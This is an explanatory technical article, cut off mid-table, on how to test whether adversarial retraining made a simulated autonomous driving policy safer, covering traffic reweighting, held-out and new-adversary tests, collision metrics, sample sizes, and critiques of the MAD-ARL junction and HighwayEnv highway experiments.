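# How to test whether retraining made an autonomous driving policy safer against unpredictable road users

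## What is compared, and what would count as a safer policy

A driving policy is the software that turns what a vehicle senses into steering, braking and acceleration, or into a planned path. Developers test such policies largely in simulation, because the situations that matter most for safety are rare on real roads. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for driving software, estimates that they occur about once every 30,000 miles. In a simulator, testers can produce them on demand. They usually do this with an adversarial road user, which is a simulated car, cyclist or pedestrian whose behaviour they have chosen, or trained, to make the vehicle fail. The developers then train the policy further on its failures and test it again.

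The test compares the naïve policy, which has not yet been trained against the adversarial road user, with the retrained policy, which is the same policy after that training. If the retrained policy collides less often, it may have become better at coping with surprises, but it may also have become good at coping with one particular opponent, or have started driving very slowly. The drop in collisions can look the same in each case, so a tester must choose carefully which road users to test against and which outcomes to count.

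### A car in the next lane

On a two-lane road, the ego vehicle, meaning the vehicle that the policy under test drives, is about to move into the next lane behind another car. That car may keep its lane, cut in front of the ego vehicle, or brake hard. Its position and speed do not reliably show which it will do, so the cut-in and the braking are uncertain manoeuvres, meaning actions by another road user that the ego vehicle cannot predict with confidence. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW assessed its first "eyes-off" driving system, classes the behaviour of other traffic as aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that more data does not remove.

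The policy therefore has to act before the other car's intention is clear. If it brakes at the first hint of a cut-in, it will often brake when the other car was going to stay in its lane, and the car behind may run into it. If it waits until the cut-in is clear, it may brake too late to avoid a collision.

A scenario consists of the road layout, the starting positions and the behaviour of the other road users, and an episode is one run of a scenario. A test of this trade-off has to be closed-loop, meaning that the policy's actions change what happens next. An open-loop test scores the policy's plans against a fixed recording, in which other road users cannot react to a needless stop.

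### How the policy and its opponent learn

Developers train driving policies in two main ways. In imitation learning the policy learns to reproduce recorded driving. In reinforcement learning it drives in a simulator and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a formula that scores each step. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduces a training method named ADV-0, uses a typical one, with credit for progress along the route and heavy penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

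J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

the expected sum of the rewards R for taking action aₜ in situation sₜ, with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary driving logs contain hardly any aggressive cut-ins, so a policy that has learned from them has had little practice.

The adversary can also learn by reinforcement, rewarded for making the other policy fail. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Policies*, using games between simulated humanoid robots. They froze the victim's policy and trained an adversary to beat it. The frozen victim becomes part of the environment, so the two-player game reduces to an ordinary learning problem with a single learner. The adversary needs to observe only the victim's actions, not the inside of its network. Freezing is also realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then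 leave it unchanged.

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, applied the idea to a simulated highway. The adversary drove the lead car, and the policy under test drove the car behind it. At each step the adversary received a reward of 1 divided by the time gap between the cars, capped at 100, so the reward rose as the gap shrank. The researchers limited the adversary's acceleration to between −6 and 2 m/s² to keep its driving plausible. The adversary found a flaw in a policy trained by imitation, which sped up to close any gap longer than two seconds, even if the lead car was already slowing down. The adversary learned to wait until the follower sped up and then brake as hard as it could.

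To retrain the driving policy, the developers swap the roles, freezing the adversary and letting the policy learn. They can stop after one swap or keep alternating which of the two learns, as in ADV-0.

### Expected harm over a stated mix of scenarios

Werling and colleagues start from a common definition of risk as "expected harm". For a sudden event such as a car that abruptly enters the lane ahead, they break it into four factors:

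injury rate = rate of the scenario × probability of a hazardous response × probability of a collision × probability of an injury

Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, add up the same kind of product over all the scenarios in which the system is meant to operate. For a before-and-after test, the quantity sought is the difference between two such sums:

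ΔH = Σₛ P(s) × [ H(retrained, s) − H(naïve, s) ]

Here P(s) is the share of scenario s in the traffic of interest, and H is the expected harm when the given policy encounters that scenario. A negative ΔH means that retraining made the policy safer for that traffic. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe an acceptance rule of this form, known by its French initials GAMAB ("overall at least as good"), which compares a new system with its predecessor. Because the rule applies only to the overall result, a policy can satisfy it and still have become worse in some scenarios.

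Retraining is meant to change the response, whereas an adversary deliberately changes the rate of the scenario. A result against an adversary therefore gives ΔH for a world in which people drive like the adversary. The invented figures below show how much this value can differ from the one for ordinary traffic. They treat every collision as equally harmful, although real collisions vary in harm.

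| The other car | Share of episodes, training adversary | Share of episodes, ordinary traffic | Naïve policy collides | Retrained policy collides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its lane | 10% | 98.9% | 0% | 0.2% |
| cuts in | 80% | 0.1% | 30% | 2% |
| brakes hard | 10% | 1% | 10% | 15% |

The retrained policy brakes at any sign of a cut-in. When the other car stays in its lane, the braking is needless, and once in 500 episodes a car behind runs into the ego vehicle.

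Against the training adversary the collision probabilities are:

- naïve: 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.25
- retrained: 0.1 × 0.002 + 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.031

Collisions fall from 25% to 3.1%, a reduction of almost nine tenths. In ordinary traffic the same two policies give:

- naïve: 0.989 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0013
- retrained: 0.989 × 0.002 + 0.001 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0035

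Collisions rise from 0.13% to 0.35%. The retrained policy is about 2.7 times as likely to crash on an ordinary day.

The training worked correctly, since the new behaviour greatly reduces collisions in the adversary's world. Better handling of cut-ins there removes 22.4 percentage points of collisions, while needless braking adds only 0.02. In ordinary traffic, the same change in behaviour removes 0.028 points and adds 0.198. Needless braking accounts for nine tenths of the net increase. Even without it, the retrained policy's collision rate would be 0.15%, still slightly above the original's, because it responds worse to hard braking. If the other figures stayed the same, cut-ins would have to make up more than about 0.9% of encounters, nearly nine times their actual share, for the retrained policy to be safer than the original.

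So a claim that retraining made the policy safer is incomplete without a description of the traffic it applies to. A tester who knows how often each manoeuvre occurs in ordinary traffic can reweight adversarial results to match, as in the sums above.

### Four test conditions

Since the answer depends on the traffic, a tester needs to run both policies under more than one condition.

The tester first runs the retrained policy against the adversary used in retraining, in the same scenarios. If the policy still fails, the retraining did not work and the tester can stop. Success shows that the policy has learned something, though possibly only how to handle that particular adversary.

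A held-out test uses scenarios or adversaries that played no part in the retraining. In the example, it might be a car that drifts halfway across the line and back, a manoeuvre not in the table. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning helped, both on the recorded scenes used for tuning and on a separate set, with the adversary at its original intensity and at a higher one. A stricter test uses a different scenario generator (the program that produces the adversarial scenarios, usually by altering recorded traffic). *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) found that driving policies tend to do best on scenarios from the generator used in their training. New scenarios from that generator are therefore a milder test than they appear.

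For the third condition, the tester freezes the retrained policy and trains a new adversary against it, with at least as much training as the first adversary had. In the example, an adversary free to pick any of the three manoeuvres would always cut in against the naïve policy, causing a collision in 30% of episodes. Against the retrained policy, it would switch to braking and cause a collision in 15%. By this measure, retraining halved the worst-case collision rate, a much smaller improvement than the drop from 25% to 3.1%.

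The last condition, ordinary traffic, has manoeuvres in roughly the proportions in which they occur on the road. It is the only condition that estimates how retraining affects the people who will share the road with the vehicle. Testing in ordinary traffic takes many episodes, because in 1,000 of them the example's policies would have on average 1.3 and 3.5 collisions, too few to tell the policies apart with any confidence.

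Gleave and colleagues ran three of the four conditions on one victim, in a game where a runner tries to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker won 87% of games before the victim was fine-tuned and about 10% afterwards. A new adversary trained against the fine-tuned victim won at least as often as the first one had. Encouragingly, though, it could no longer win by confusing the victim from a distance and had to trip it up. A victim fine-tuned only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal opponent, which corresponds to ordinary traffic. Training against both opponents reduced this problem, but the normal opponent's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. These were robots in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, while road users mostly want to avoid each other, but a tester should still look for the same pattern.

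Repeatedly retraining a policy against new adversaries does not guarantee that it will withstand the next one. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) alternated between training a program for the board game Go and training an adversary against it. With enough search per move, the program typically beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. But a new adversary trained against the final version could still exploit it.

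Finding no collisions is weak evidence of safety unless the search was long. Kuutti and colleagues ran 50,000 episodes against each of two policies and caused 11,227 collisions with the policy trained by imitation and 16 with the one trained by reinforcement learning. In one speed range, the adversary was trained in runs of 2,500 episodes and needed an average of 2,451 to cause its first collision with the reinforcement learning policy. If the runs had been slightly shorter, the search could have found no collisions in that range.

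The same experiment shows that a change in test conditions can reverse a ranking. In an earlier ten-hour test with manually defined lead-car behaviour, neither policy collided, and the one trained by imitation looked safer because it kept a larger minimum gap (1.74 seconds against 1.11). Xu and colleagues found a similar reversal among four policies trained by reinforcement learning. The policy with the best overall score in benign scenarios (0.833) had the worst in safety-critical ones (0.497). Both studies compare different policies rather than one policy before and after retraining, but they give good reason not to infer results under one condition from results under another.

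### What the usual metrics leave out

The simplest definition of collision rate is the share of episodes in which the ego vehicle collides with anything, but some studies define it differently. *CCFM* (2026) counts only collisions between the ego vehicle and the adversary. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) uses the term for the number of impacts in a run, so a car that hits another car and then a barrier counts as two. These choices can change a conclusion. If the example's tester counted only collisions with the car in the next lane, the results would leave out rear-end crashes, and the collision rate in ordinary traffic would rise from 0.13% to 0.15% instead of from 0.13% to 0.35%. Under all of these definitions, a touch at walking pace counts the same as a crash at highway speed, and a near miss of a few centimetres is not counted.

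Time to collision is one attempt to measure narrow escapes. For a car following another in the same lane, it is the gap between them divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. An ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 20 m/s, has a time to collision of three seconds. Testers take the lowest value in an episode or count the episodes that fall below a threshold. *Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* (2023) notes that thresholds in the literature range from one to three seconds. The choice of threshold can change how many "conflicts" a study counts, so testers should fix it before looking at the results.

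The larger problem is that the simple formula for time to collision assumes both cars will hold their lane and speed, and an uncertain manoeuvre breaks that assumption. Just before the car in the next lane cuts in, the predicted paths do not meet, so the time to collision is infinite. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, consider the metric suitable for car-following but much less valid at intersections, where a simple motion model rarely predicts that two vehicles will be at the same point at the same time. They advise using several metrics together.

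Time headway is the gap divided by the speed of the following car. It does not depend on whether the gap is closing, so it can flag a car that follows too closely at a matched speed. Two cars 15 metres apart, both at 30 m/s, have a headway of half a second and an infinite time to collision. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers below 0.9, and that Swedish police use a threshold of one second. Mamdoohi, Zavareh and colleagues compared such indicators and found that almost every event that counted as a conflict by time to collision also had a headway below the critical value, while many events with a short headway counted as safe by time to collision. However, headway can miss the danger of a closing gap. It can be above two seconds even when the car ahead is braking hard, and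 the imitation policy of Kuutti and colleagues sped up in that situation.

Time to first collision measures how long the ego vehicle drives before it crashes. A longer time suggests a safer policy, but episodes without a collision have no such time, so the tester has to decide how to handle them. Suppose the naïve policy collides in two of ten episodes, after 2 and 10 seconds, and retraining prevents the later crash. The average over the crashes falls from 6 seconds to 2, although the policy has improved. Kuutti and colleagues counted the episodes until the adversary's first success and entered 0.0 where it never succeeded, which, read literally, ranks the best policy in the table as the worst. A lower collision rate also doesn't always come with a longer time to first collision. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021),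 retraining against one of the adversaries lengthened the time to first collision for only one of two driving policies, while the collision rate fell markedly for both.

A parked car would score well on every measure so far, so route completion, the share of the planned route that the ego vehicle covers, is used to identify policies that avoid collisions by driving less. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, one policy had a slightly lower collision rate than another, 0.78 against 0.83, but covered only 47% of the route, compared with 65%. The first policy had less opportunity to crash, so the collision rates alone are not enough to determine which policy drove more safely.

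Combining the two numbers into one score can reward a vehicle for stopping early. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) describes the main score for the driving simulator CARLA as route completion multiplied by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. If each infraction multiplied the factor by 0.6, a vehicle that stopped after 60% of the route without an infraction would score 60, while one that finished the route with two infractions would score 36. Entrants to CARLA's public leaderboard noticed this and began to look for the best moment to stop. CARLA replaced the penalty with a linear one to remove the incentive.

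Route completion also misses the needless braking in the example. A policy that brakes needlessly arrives later and at greater risk of being hit from behind, but its completion can stay at 100% unless a rear-end crash ends the episode. Werling and colleagues treat unnecessary braking as a hazard in its own right, with its own safety requirement. A simulator can do the equivalent by counting hard braking in episodes where the other car keeps its lane, provided that there is traffic behind the ego vehicle to react to it.

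## One junction and the same adversary: the MAD-ARL experiment

The simplest before-and-after test uses one scenario and one adversary. Sharif and Marijan ran such a test at a T-junction in the CARLA simulator, using a framework they called MAD-ARL ("Multi-Agent Driving with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning"). They described it in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Policies* (2021) and published the final version as *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2022). They ran the whole procedure twice, each time with a different adversary. Retraining cut collisions sharply with one adversary and increased them with the other. The change in time to first collision did not clearly match the change in collisions in either case.

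### Three cars at a junction

Two cars under test must drive straight across the junction, while the adversary starts nearby and aims to turn left. The cars do not communicate. Each receives an 84 × 84 pixel image from a front camera and chooses among nine steering, throttle and braking commands.

Sharif and Marijan first trained the two cars for 610 episodes without an adversary. They then froze both policies and trained the adversary for 101 episodes against one of them. Finally, they retrained the cars for 306 episodes with the trained adversary in the scene. Each test, before and after retraining, consisted of 50 episodes of 2,000 simulation steps.

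Leaving aside a constant for lane-keeping, the rewards at each step were:

- cars under test: progress + speed/10 − 100 × collisions − 0.5 × off-road errors
- collision-seeking adversary: progress + speed/10 + 5 × collisions + 0.05 × off-road errors
- off-road adversary: progress + speed/10 + 0.05 × off-road errors

"Collisions" adds two yes-or-no values, one for hitting a vehicle and one for hitting an object. "Off-road errors" adds one for leaving the road at the junction and one for leaving the lane. Neither adversary's reward formula has a term for mistakes by the cars under test. The collision-seeking adversary gets the same reward for hitting an object as for hitting a car. In the off-road adversary's formula, the speed term is 1 at a speed of 10 in the formula's units, ten times the largest possible off-road bonus. That adversary is therefore rewarded mostly for driving fast, with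 no penalty for crashing.

That adversary nevertheless caused more trouble than the one that earned a reward for collisions:

| Adversary | Measure | Car 1 before | Car 1 after | Car 2 before | Car 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off-road | collision with cars | 0.548 | 0.083 | 0.405 | 0.070 |
| off-road | collision with other objects | 0.647 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.057 |
| off-road | off-road steering | 0.907 | 0.036 | 0.975 | 0.169 |
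| off-road | time to first collision (s) | 13.8 | 15.2 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| collision-seeking | collision with cars | 0.195 | 0.256 | 0.096 | 0.393 |
| collision-seeking | collision with other objects | 0 | 0 | 0.153 | 0.191 |
| collision-seeking | off-road steering | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.377 | 0.211 |
| collision-seeking | time to first collision (s) | 59.7 | 92.1 | 28.0 | 113.5 |

Sharif and Marijan attribute the difference to what each adversary let the cars practise. The off-road adversary kept enough distance for the cars to learn to avoid a collision. The other crashed into them on purpose, and they mostly could not recover. Some of those collisions may have been unavoidable for any driver. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate this cause, because each set of retrained cars faced a different adversary in its final test.

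### What the rates measure

Sharif and Marijan calculated a percentage of error within each episode, as a value between 0 and 1, and averaged those values over the 50 episodes. A value of 0.548 therefore does not mean that 55% of episodes had a collision.

The averages do set a minimum for the number of episodes with a collision. No episode can score above 1, so an average of 0.548 over 50 episodes means car 1 hit another car in at least 28 of them, and possibly in all 50. After retraining, the average of 0.083 means it did so in at least 5, and again possibly in all 50. The number of episodes with a collision could therefore have fallen by as much as nine tenths or not at all.

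The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the time to first collision barely changed for either car with the off-road adversary. Sharif and Marijan explain that the retrained cars recovered after the first collision and went on driving safely. That would account for the large drop in the rates, but on a real road, a car that hits another after 14 seconds has still crashed, however well it drives afterwards. The retrained cars may also have crashed in fewer episodes, but the reported times would not show this if they are averaged only over episodes with a collision.

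### Later collisions, but more of them

With the collision-seeking adversary, the collision rate rose for both cars, but the first collision came later, by about 32 seconds for car 1 and 86 seconds for car 2.

Retraining can delay the first collision and still raise the collision rate. Suppose, in an invented example, that an episode lasts 200 seconds and the rate is the share of that time a car spends in contact with another car. Before retraining, the car hits the adversary after 28 seconds and stays in contact for 10, which gives a rate of 0.05. After retraining, it hits the adversary after 114 seconds and remains stuck against it until the end, which gives a rate of 0.43, more than eight times as high.

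Slow driving could also have produced the delay. Sharif and Marijan report that the cars slowed down after collisions while retraining against this adversary. A slower car reaches the junction later, so it meets the adversary later. Since they measured neither speed nor route completion, we cannot tell from their results whether the cars got better at avoiding the adversary or just arrived later. Episodes with this adversary also stopped early after a collision, which left less time for further errors, so its rates are hard to compare with those of the off-road adversary.

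When the two metrics disagree, a tester should give more weight to whether collisions happen than to when. A delay helps the people in the car only if it leads to fewer or milder collisions. The longer times before collision are therefore poor evidence that retraining against the collision-seeking adversary made the cars safer. The higher collision rates are evidence that it did not, although they depend on both the number of collisions and how long each lasted.

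The share of episodes with at least one collision would have been a better measure than either. A tester who also cares about timing can plot the share of episodes still free of collisions after each second, which keeps the collision-free episodes in the calculation. Plotting that share against metres driven also removes the advantage of driving slowly.

### What 50 episodes can resolve

Suppose that a tester does count episodes, and finds a collision in 10 of 50 before retraining and in 5 of 50 afterwards. The collision rate has halved, from 20% to 10%. But another 50 episodes with the same two policies would give somewhat different counts. For independent episodes, the usual 95% margin on the difference is

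1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two collision rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of episodes. Here it is 1.96 × √(0.16/50 + 0.09/50) = 0.139, or about 14 percentage points. The fall is 10 points plus or minus 14, so the data are compatible with anything from a rise of 4 points to a fall of 24.

This formula's approximation is poor for small counts. A textbook summary from Macmillan recommends it only when both samples have at least 10 successes and 10 failures, and five collisions are too few. A common alternative is Newcombe's interval, which combines a separate interval for each rate. According to *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*, Newcombe compared eleven methods, mostly on samples of 5 to 50, and found that this one contained the true difference more reliably than simple methods. In the example, Newcombe's interval runs from a 4.3-point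 rise to a 24.2-point fall, so the conclusion stays the same.

The tester can work out beforehand how many episodes are enough. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for two groups of equal size:

n = [ 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of episodes per policy and p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists. The 0.842 sets 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 20% to 10%, the formula gives about 200 episodes per policy, four times as many as in MAD-ARL. For a fall from 20% to 15%, it gives about 900. With 50 episodes per policy, the test has 80% power only if retraining cuts the rate from 20% to about 2.5%.

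The number of trials needed also depends on the starting rate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that telling success rates of 60% and 70% apart takes about 356 trials per policy, although that gap is also 10 points. When collisions are rare, the number of collisions limits the precision far more than the number of trials. *MOVER* (2026), a study of a driving planner, counted 29 collisions for one model and 18 for another among 15,357 checks, and treats the difference as unresolved. The margin of error on a difference between two small counts is roughly twice the square root of their sum. Here that margin is about 14, which is larger than the gap of 11.

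These calculations treat the two sets of episodes as independent. If the tester runs both policies from the same starting conditions and compares them pair by pair, fewer runs may be enough. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 matched pairs.

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the MAD-ARL averages. Values between 0 and 1 vary most when every episode scores either 0 or 1, so the margin for shares of episodes is roughly an upper limit on the margin for the averages. With the off-road adversary, the collision rates fell by 46.5 and 33.5 points. The margins are at most about 16 and 15, so chance differences between episodes are unlikely to explain the drops. With the collision-seeking adversary, the 30-point rise for car 2 also exceeds its margin of 16, but the 6-point rise for car 1 could be due to chance.

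### Fifty runs of one scenario

Those margins cover only the variation expected if the same policies repeated the same test. Each car had one fixed starting point and one fixed destination, so the 50 episodes were 50 attempts at a single scenario, and even 5,000 attempts would provide little evidence about other junctions. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes the equivalent point about robot hands, that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects were tested, however many times the robot tries each one.

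Some of the variation between episodes may come from the simulator. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision and then diverged. The MAD-ARL rates depend heavily on what happens after the first collision, the part of an episode that CARLA reproduces least reliably.

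Training is random too. Sharif and Marijan retrained the cars only once against each adversary, and a second run might have produced noticeably better or worse drivers. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) repeated a training experiment in another driving simulator, MetaDrive, with 50 test episodes per trained policy. The overall catastrophe rate shifted by 7 to 8 points between repetitions, and on the easiest level the rates for individual policies ranged from 8% to 50%. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), a CARLA study, tests each trained policy for 60 episodes in each of two unfamiliar towns, but treats each training run as one independent observation when it calculates its intervals. A tester needs several retrained policies to claim that a retraining method works. The two cars in MAD-ARL are not two independent trials, because they shared every episode and sometimes collided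 with each other.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from training against the adversary. Retraining gave the cars 133,888 more training steps at the junction, on top of the original 300,672. Car 1 scored 0.036 for off-road steering after retraining, against the off-road adversary. Before retraining, it had scored 0.093 with no adversary, so it may simply have needed more training. A fairer comparison would give a copy of each naïve policy the same amount of extra training without the adversary, then test it against the adversary.

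Sharif and Marijan tested the retrained cars only against the adversary they had trained with. They had two adversaries and two sets of retrained cars, so they could have run a held-out test without further training by testing each set against the other adversary. They left the effect of retraining the adversary to future work. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), a later study of left turns across traffic, alternates between training the adversary and training the driving policy so that the policy does not overfit to fixed attacks. It also tests the policy under conditions that differ from training.

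Sharif and Marijan do not report how the retrained cars performed without an adversary. The naïve cars had hit no other cars in that condition, so retraining could only have matched or worsened that record. Another 50 episodes at the same junction would have revealed any large deterioration.

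## No collisions, but at minimum speed: a highway experiment

Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella (2024), in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car to cause collisions on a simulated highway, then retrained the car it targeted until the collisions stopped. The retrained car avoided collisions by driving at the lowest speed the simulator allows. The study used ten training runs at each stage and 20,000 test episodes for each policy, whereas MAD-ARL had one retraining run per adversary and 50 test episodes.

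### An adversary that also has to drive well

The experiment uses HighwayEnv, a simple simulator, with two cars on a two-lane road. The ego vehicle starts behind the adversary. Once a second, each car chooses to change lane left or right, accelerate, decelerate, or keep its current lane and speed. Speeds range from 20 to 30 m/s. An episode ends after 30 seconds, at a collision, or when the ego vehicle overtakes the adversary. The overtaking rule stops the adversary from learning to ram the ego vehicle from behind.

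The ego vehicle's reward at each step is

0.4 × speed + 0.1 × right lane − 1 × collision

where speed counts as 0 at 20 m/s and 1 at 30 m/s, and the other two terms are yes-or-no values. Doreste and colleagues rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1.

The adversary begins as a copy of the ego vehicle's policy, so it can already drive. Its reward keeps the speed and lane terms, drops the collision penalty and adds a term for approaching the ego vehicle:

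- if the adversary is pulling away: minus the difference in forward speed, minus 0.01
- if the cars' sideways speeds differ, as in a lane change: minus a third of that difference
- otherwise: 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the cars in metres

A collision earns a bonus of up to a tenth of the rewards collected during the episode. The reward includes the driving terms because a purely hostile car could force crashes that no driver could avoid, and the ego vehicle would learn nothing from them.

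### From 95% to zero

Each training run lasted 2,000 episodes, and Doreste and colleagues tested every resulting policy ten times for 2,000 episodes. In the first stage, the car in front followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. They kept the best of the ten resulting ego policies, trained ten adversaries against it, and then retrained it ten times against the strongest adversary.

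| Ego policy | Car in front | Share of test episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| ten naïve policies | IDM car | 0.00 for eight, 0.01 and 0.09 for the others |
| best naïve policy | random driver | 0.39 on average |
| best naïve policy | ten trained adversaries | 0.90 to 1.00, average 0.95 |
| ten retrained policies | strongest adversary | 0.00 for all ten |

The cars start only 0.5 to 2 metres apart, so even the random driver, which picks any of the five actions each second, caused a collision in 39% of episodes when driving in front of the ego vehicle. The trained adversaries caused collisions in 95% of episodes, and their skill accounts for the difference. In one typical collision, both cars changed lane at the same moment. In another, the ego vehicle kept its lane and the adversary moved into it. Both times the ego vehicle failed to slow down soon enough.

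The retrained cars faced the strongest adversary from random starting positions chosen in the same way, and hit nothing. This suggests that most of the earlier collisions were avoidable, which is the kind the adversary's reward was designed to encourage.

### Why slowing down worked

Doreste and colleagues tracked the cars' speeds over 100 episodes that began at 25 m/s. Behind the IDM car, the naïve policy reached 30 m/s after about four seconds. Behind the adversary, it also sped up at first while the adversary slowed, and the episodes lasted about three seconds. The retrained policy slowed to 20 m/s, and every episode ran for the full 30 seconds. Since overtaking would have ended an episode, the car evidently stayed behind the adversary in all 100. At 20 m/s it covers about 600 metres in an episode, versus 900 metres at 30 m/s.

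Doreste and colleagues describe the strategy as "drive slow, drive safe", but it relies on the simulator's minimum speed. No car can choose to drive below 20 m/s, so a follower at that speed cannot catch up with a leader in its own lane. On a real highway, the leader can brake to a standstill. They say that the retrained car keeps a safe distance, but they do not report the gap. If it stayed at two metres, the time headway would be a tenth of a second.

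The reward also favoured staying behind. After the rescaling, a car in the right lane earns 0.73 per step at the minimum speed of 20 m/s and 1 at 30 m/s. Thirty seconds at minimum speed earn 22 points, while a car that safely overtakes after five seconds can earn at most 5, because overtaking ends the episode. These totals are undiscounted sums of rewards, which the paper gives as the objective.

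Doreste and colleagues question how likely a car is to meet such an adversary on a real road, and accept that a large loss of speed could count as worse driving if the car goes slowly for no reason. They propose treating the collision penalty as the car's aversion to risk. Reducing the penalty from −1 to −0.5 or −0.1 might produce a faster car that occasionally crashes when another driver is strongly adversarial, but they left testing this to future work.

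Under these rules, a smaller crash penalty might not change much. With a penalty of −0.1, the rescaled reward at minimum speed is 0.33 per step, or 10 points over the episode. A car that crashes after three seconds earns less than 3 points. Most of what a car loses by crashing is the reward it can no longer collect, and it still loses that reward when the penalty is smaller.

Two studies from 2026 varied the penalty by giving it to the driving policy as an input. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) drew each car's penalty at random between 0 and 1. Cars with a penalty below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, compared with the 19% expected if the penalty made no difference. However, a crash ended the drive only for cars with a penalty of at least 0.5, which further reduced the low-penalty cars' incentive to avoid crashing.

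Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, cut the penalty to a tenth and tested the policy in 1,000 busy scenarios. The ego vehicle's mean speed rose by only 0.21 m/s, from 8.95 m/s. The share of scenarios with a collision that was its fault rose from 3.7% to 4.9%, but this increase of 12 collisions could be chance, since it is within the margin of about 19 for two counts of this size.

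Driving more slowly did not improve safety much there either. When Distelzweig and colleagues halved the speed limit in the policy's reward, mean speed fell by a quarter, but at-fault collisions only fell from 3.7% to 3.6%. Violations of the comfort limits on acceleration and jerk rose from 0.62 to 4.83 per episode, presumably because the car braked more often. Sudden braking makes it more likely that another car will hit the ego vehicle from behind, and the at-fault count excludes most of those crashes.

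### Separating a real gain from extra caution

HighwayEnv has no destination, so testers cannot use route completion to detect excessive caution. They can use the distance covered in a fixed time instead. Where there is a route, testers need to report speed as well as completion, because a slow car can still finish.

An evaluation should count needless braking separately, because average speed can hide a few sudden stops. Claims Journal (2025) reports that unexpected braking by Zoox's self-driving vehicles led to two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports success rate, collision rate, speed and acceleration together for both normal and adversarial scenarios.

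The normal scenarios are particularly important for the highway experiment because the adversary nearly always slows down. A test against it cannot show whether the retrained car has learned to respond to braking or just to drive at 20 m/s. Slowing down is good driving behind a car that brakes, but not behind one that holds its speed. Doreste and colleagues do not report how the retrained policies drove behind the IDM car. A few hundred episodes with that car would probably have been enough to tell.

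A tester can plot each policy as a point, with progress on the horizontal axis and failure rate on the vertical. The best policies are at the lower right. If retraining moves a policy's point down without moving it left, the policy fails less often and makes at least as much progress as before. If the point moves down and to the left, the policy may simply have become more cautious.

The tester can limit the naïve policy's top speed to 28, 26, 24, 22 and 20 m/s, test each version and join the points into a curve. The curve shows how much safer a speed limiter alone would make the policy. A retrained policy has learned more than to drive slowly only if it lies below that curve. In HighwayEnv, the version limited to 20 m/s would probably crash very rarely too, since the leader cannot drive any slower than that. The experiment therefore does not establish that retraining achieved more than a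 speed limiter would have.

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer published an early plot of this kind in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their car had to keep or change lane on an empty three-lane road while an adversary disturbed its steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum values. Leaving the road counted as a failure. They compared a policy trained without disturbances with four trained against an adversary, running each 500 times per test. They plotted failure rate against average reward for speed, smoothness and lane position, and removed the failure penalty from the reward so that a failure would not count on both axes.

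Most of the adversarially trained policies failed more often and earned less reward than the ordinary one. When Ma and colleagues changed the car's steering limits or axle positions, one policy failed less often for slightly less reward. Its adversary had earned a bonus for staying below the maximum disturbance, and the policy and adversary had each trained against the other's average past behaviour. By the test above, this policy may still have only traded progress for safety. The plot of failures against reward at least shows how much progress it lost, and which policies lost progress without becoming safer.

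The results of Distelzweig and colleagues for five planners, in the same 1,000 scenarios with IDM traffic, show how to read such a plot:

| Planner | Goals reached | At-fault collisions | Collisions per 100 goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, follows its lane | 15.4% | 1.7% | 11 |
| PDM, picks the best of 15 rule-based plans | 24.8% | 1.7% | 7 |
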